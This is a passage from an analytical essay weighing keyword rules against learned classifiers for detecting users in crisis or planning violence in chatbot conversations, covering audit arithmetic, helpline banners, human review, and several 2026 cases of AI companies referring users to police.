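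Let *R* be the number of missed cases that audits recover for the rule, over and above any that they recover for the classifier. Let *C* be the number of extra false alarms that people get cancelled in time because the rule is readable. Let a miss be *k* times as bad as a false alarm. With the total held at 1,350, each recovered case takes the place of a false alarm, so it is worth *k* + 1. The classifier's lead is worth 50 × (*k* + 1), and the rule draws level when:

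*R* = 50 − *C*/(*k* + 1)

| How bad a miss is, in false alarms | Cases to recover if no extra alarms are cancelled | Cases to recover if 150 are cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 43 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 |

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier banner example, contesting flags is worth almost nothing and audits must recover all fifty cases. If a miss is only twice as bad, as in the police example, 150 cancelled alarms make up for the whole loss. The true number of justified police visits would be far below 500, so the last row shows only roughly how the balance shifts. If 75 people in real danger contested a correct flag and got it cancelled, the benefit of those 150 cancellations would be gone.

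Fifty cases are a third of those the rule misses, and reading unflagged messages at random is a slow way to find them. Finding one missed case can recover many others if they share a phrase, but adding that phrase to the rule also brings in false alarms. To stay at 1,350 flags, the rule's author then has to remove as many flags elsewhere as the phrase added.

A quicker method is to run the classifier silently and read the conversations that it flags but the keyword rule does not. But the operator would then already have found people in crisis, and it would be hard to defend withholding a helpline number from them while updating the word list.

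Changing language raises the requirement. Suppose new wording makes the rule lose 10 of its cases each month and the classifier only 4, because the classifier can sometimes infer the meaning of an unfamiliar word from context, and that a good audit programme restores 15 cases a month to the rule.

| After six months | Rule catches | Classifier catches |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody updates either | 290 | 376 |
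| Audits repair the rule; nobody retrains the classifier | 380 | 376 |
| Audits repair the rule; retraining restores the classifier every two months | 380 | 400 |

Without audits, the rule's readability goes unused and the gap widens from 50 to 86, making the rule the worse choice. With audits, the rule overtakes a neglected classifier in the sixth month. By then, however, in a service that handles a million messages a month, the rule will have missed 165 more people than the classifier, and it will need about another half-year to make up that difference. Improving the list later also doesn't help the people the rule has already missed.

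With regular retraining, the classifier still outperforms the keyword rules at six months, and some companies, such as Gaggle, have said they do this. The rates here are guesses, but an operator could measure its own by testing both detectors on newly labelled messages every month.

### Four responses to a flag

The same detector can set off very different responses.

| Response | Can the operator undo a mistake? | Can the person contest it? | Cost of a miss | Who is likely to check |
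|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | Yes, almost at once | Little need | Someone in crisis may get no number | Few outsiders |
| Changed reply | Usually | Only if they notice | The chatbot may supply something harmful | Mostly the operator |
| Human review | No, the reader cannot unread it | Rarely, since they may not know | Nobody looks at a serious case | Reviewers see false alarms, not misses |
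| Report to police or school | Often not | Yes, but usually afterwards | Possibly a death | Police or school staff, case by case |

For a helpline banner, the more accurate detector is normally the better choice. A false alarm briefly irritates the user, who has little need to know what triggered it. A miss matters less if the chatbot itself gives out the number, as Ash usually did when its classifier missed a case, but not every product has such a good backup. A word list is still reasonable for a small service with no labelled data and no way to test a model, because the operator doesn't know that the classifier is better.

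A changed reply is less visible to the user. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer more conservatively when recent chats show warning signs of violence, and could end a chat if the user keeps fixating on hurting another person. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the company is also working to apply the stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. A thriller writer, or an adult the age model mistakes for a teenager, could get less detailed answers without knowing it.

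*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same announcement included limits on details of past mass attacks, which apply regardless of a user's age. Because these limits apply to everyone, they cannot single out the wrong person, but they also restrict historians and journalists. When a detector does single people out, telling them that a limit is in force would help them more than a readable model would, because they could then rephrase, explain or look elsewhere. But someone planning violence would get the same notice.

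At equal alarm volume, the classifier exposes 950 harmless private messages to human reviewers and the rule exposes 1,000, so the more accurate detector is also the less intrusive one here. This weakens the apparent case for insisting on a legible detector when a stranger will read what someone wrote in confidence. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and lets people appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but someone whose conversation a reviewer reads and dismisses has no decision to appeal.

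Publishing the rules would let users know which words might lead a person to read their conversation, but it could also teach people in distress to avoid those words. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article about a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI reported, makes the broader point that users who fear monitoring may censor themselves and hide risks that others need to know about. An operator can avoid some of this by publishing the kinds of risk that lead to review but not the word list.

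The argument for a legible detector is strongest when the result is a report to police or a school. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country, no count of resulting charges and no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, but the company has not committed to publishing these details. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how often the referrals are wrong.

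In June 2026, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI reported his messages about killing his eight-year-old son. Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), a republished BBC article, reports that officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. A police chief said the findings corroborated everything OpenAI had supplied. The man denies any intent to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody before delays in the investigation led to his release, and prosecutors had not charged him as of mid-September.

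*佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a clearer case in Florida, in which a 25-year-old man wrote to ChatGPT about murdering his former girlfriend. She had kept the threatening messages he sent her, and he pleaded guilty to three felonies in August. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another Florida case, in which a woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

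In the first Florida case, evidence outside the chat settled the matter, so a readable detector would have added little. A complete record of the conversation might have helped the accused in both that case and the Brazilian one. The Florida file contained only the user's side, and Brazilian investigators say the same of theirs, according to the Ukrainian legal publication Закон і Бізнес's *«Окрема думка» реальності* (2026). Without the chatbot's replies, a court can't tell whether the chatbot encouraged the user or the two were writing a story.

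Failures after detection can be terrible too. OpenAI had already banned the account of the person behind the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not told the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Sam Altman's apology for that failure. The detector had flagged the account, so neither a better classifier nor a readable rule would have changed the outcome, and the decision people made after the flag needed examining instead.

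Neither detector in the invented example should trigger such a report by itself. About 26% of the rule's flags and 30% of the classifier's are true cases of any kind, below the one-in-three chance required in the earlier police example. A keyword match would be easy to understand, but the presence of a word in a message is a poor reason to send an officer to somebody's home.

### Dividing the work by consequence

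These cases suggest that an operator can use different detectors for different purposes. The operator could use a learned detector to choose who sees a banner or gets a more careful reply, but require grounds that another person can inspect before taking any coercive step. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) supports the general idea, arguing that high-stakes decisions need very different handling from low-stakes ones such as online advertising.

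The inspectable grounds would be a written record of the messages that caused concern, the surrounding conversation with the chatbot's replies, the criterion the messages met, and the name or role of whoever decided. A police officer, a parent or a court could dispute each item without knowing anything about the classifier. In the invented example, the operator would still show the banner in the 50 extra cases the classifier catches, and the legibility requirement would apply only to the few conversations that might lead to a report.

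OpenAI's process already works roughly this way. People review flags, and the more serious cases also get an investigation that uses structured criteria. But outsiders have no way to examine the grounds for decisions or the error rate.

The division works less well when it is hard to keep a mild step, such as showing a banner, separate from a coercive one, such as a threat investigation. A law or school policy may force someone to act on a flag, as Tennessee's reporting law did. Records of earlier flags can also make a later message look more dangerous than it would alone. An operator might therefore need to keep the flags that trigger banners out of any threat investigation, even though this would mean missing warnings that only make sense together.

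Careful review cannot correct for a classifier that wrongly flags one group more often than another. Suppose the classifier raises 60 false alarms about one group and 30 about another of the same size, and reviewers wrongly approve one in ten from each. Six innocent people in the first group and three in the second would then face a report, even though the reviewers treated everyone alike and every file contains written reasons. An auditor therefore has to examine the classifier's errors by group as well as the files. Reviewers may also agree too readily with a flag because it looks official.

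Small services may have no reviewers, and urgent threats leave little time for review. Brazilian police arrested the farmer on June 19 because they believed he meant to kill his son by June 20. In such a case, it may be reasonable to expect only a short record before the report and a full one soon after.

The hardest problem is that criteria strict enough to check easily, such as a named target, a weapon and a date, miss people who reveal less. OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. Flexibility catches some of those users, but it also makes a wrong referral harder to dispute, because the accused person can't point to a condition that the messages failed to meet.
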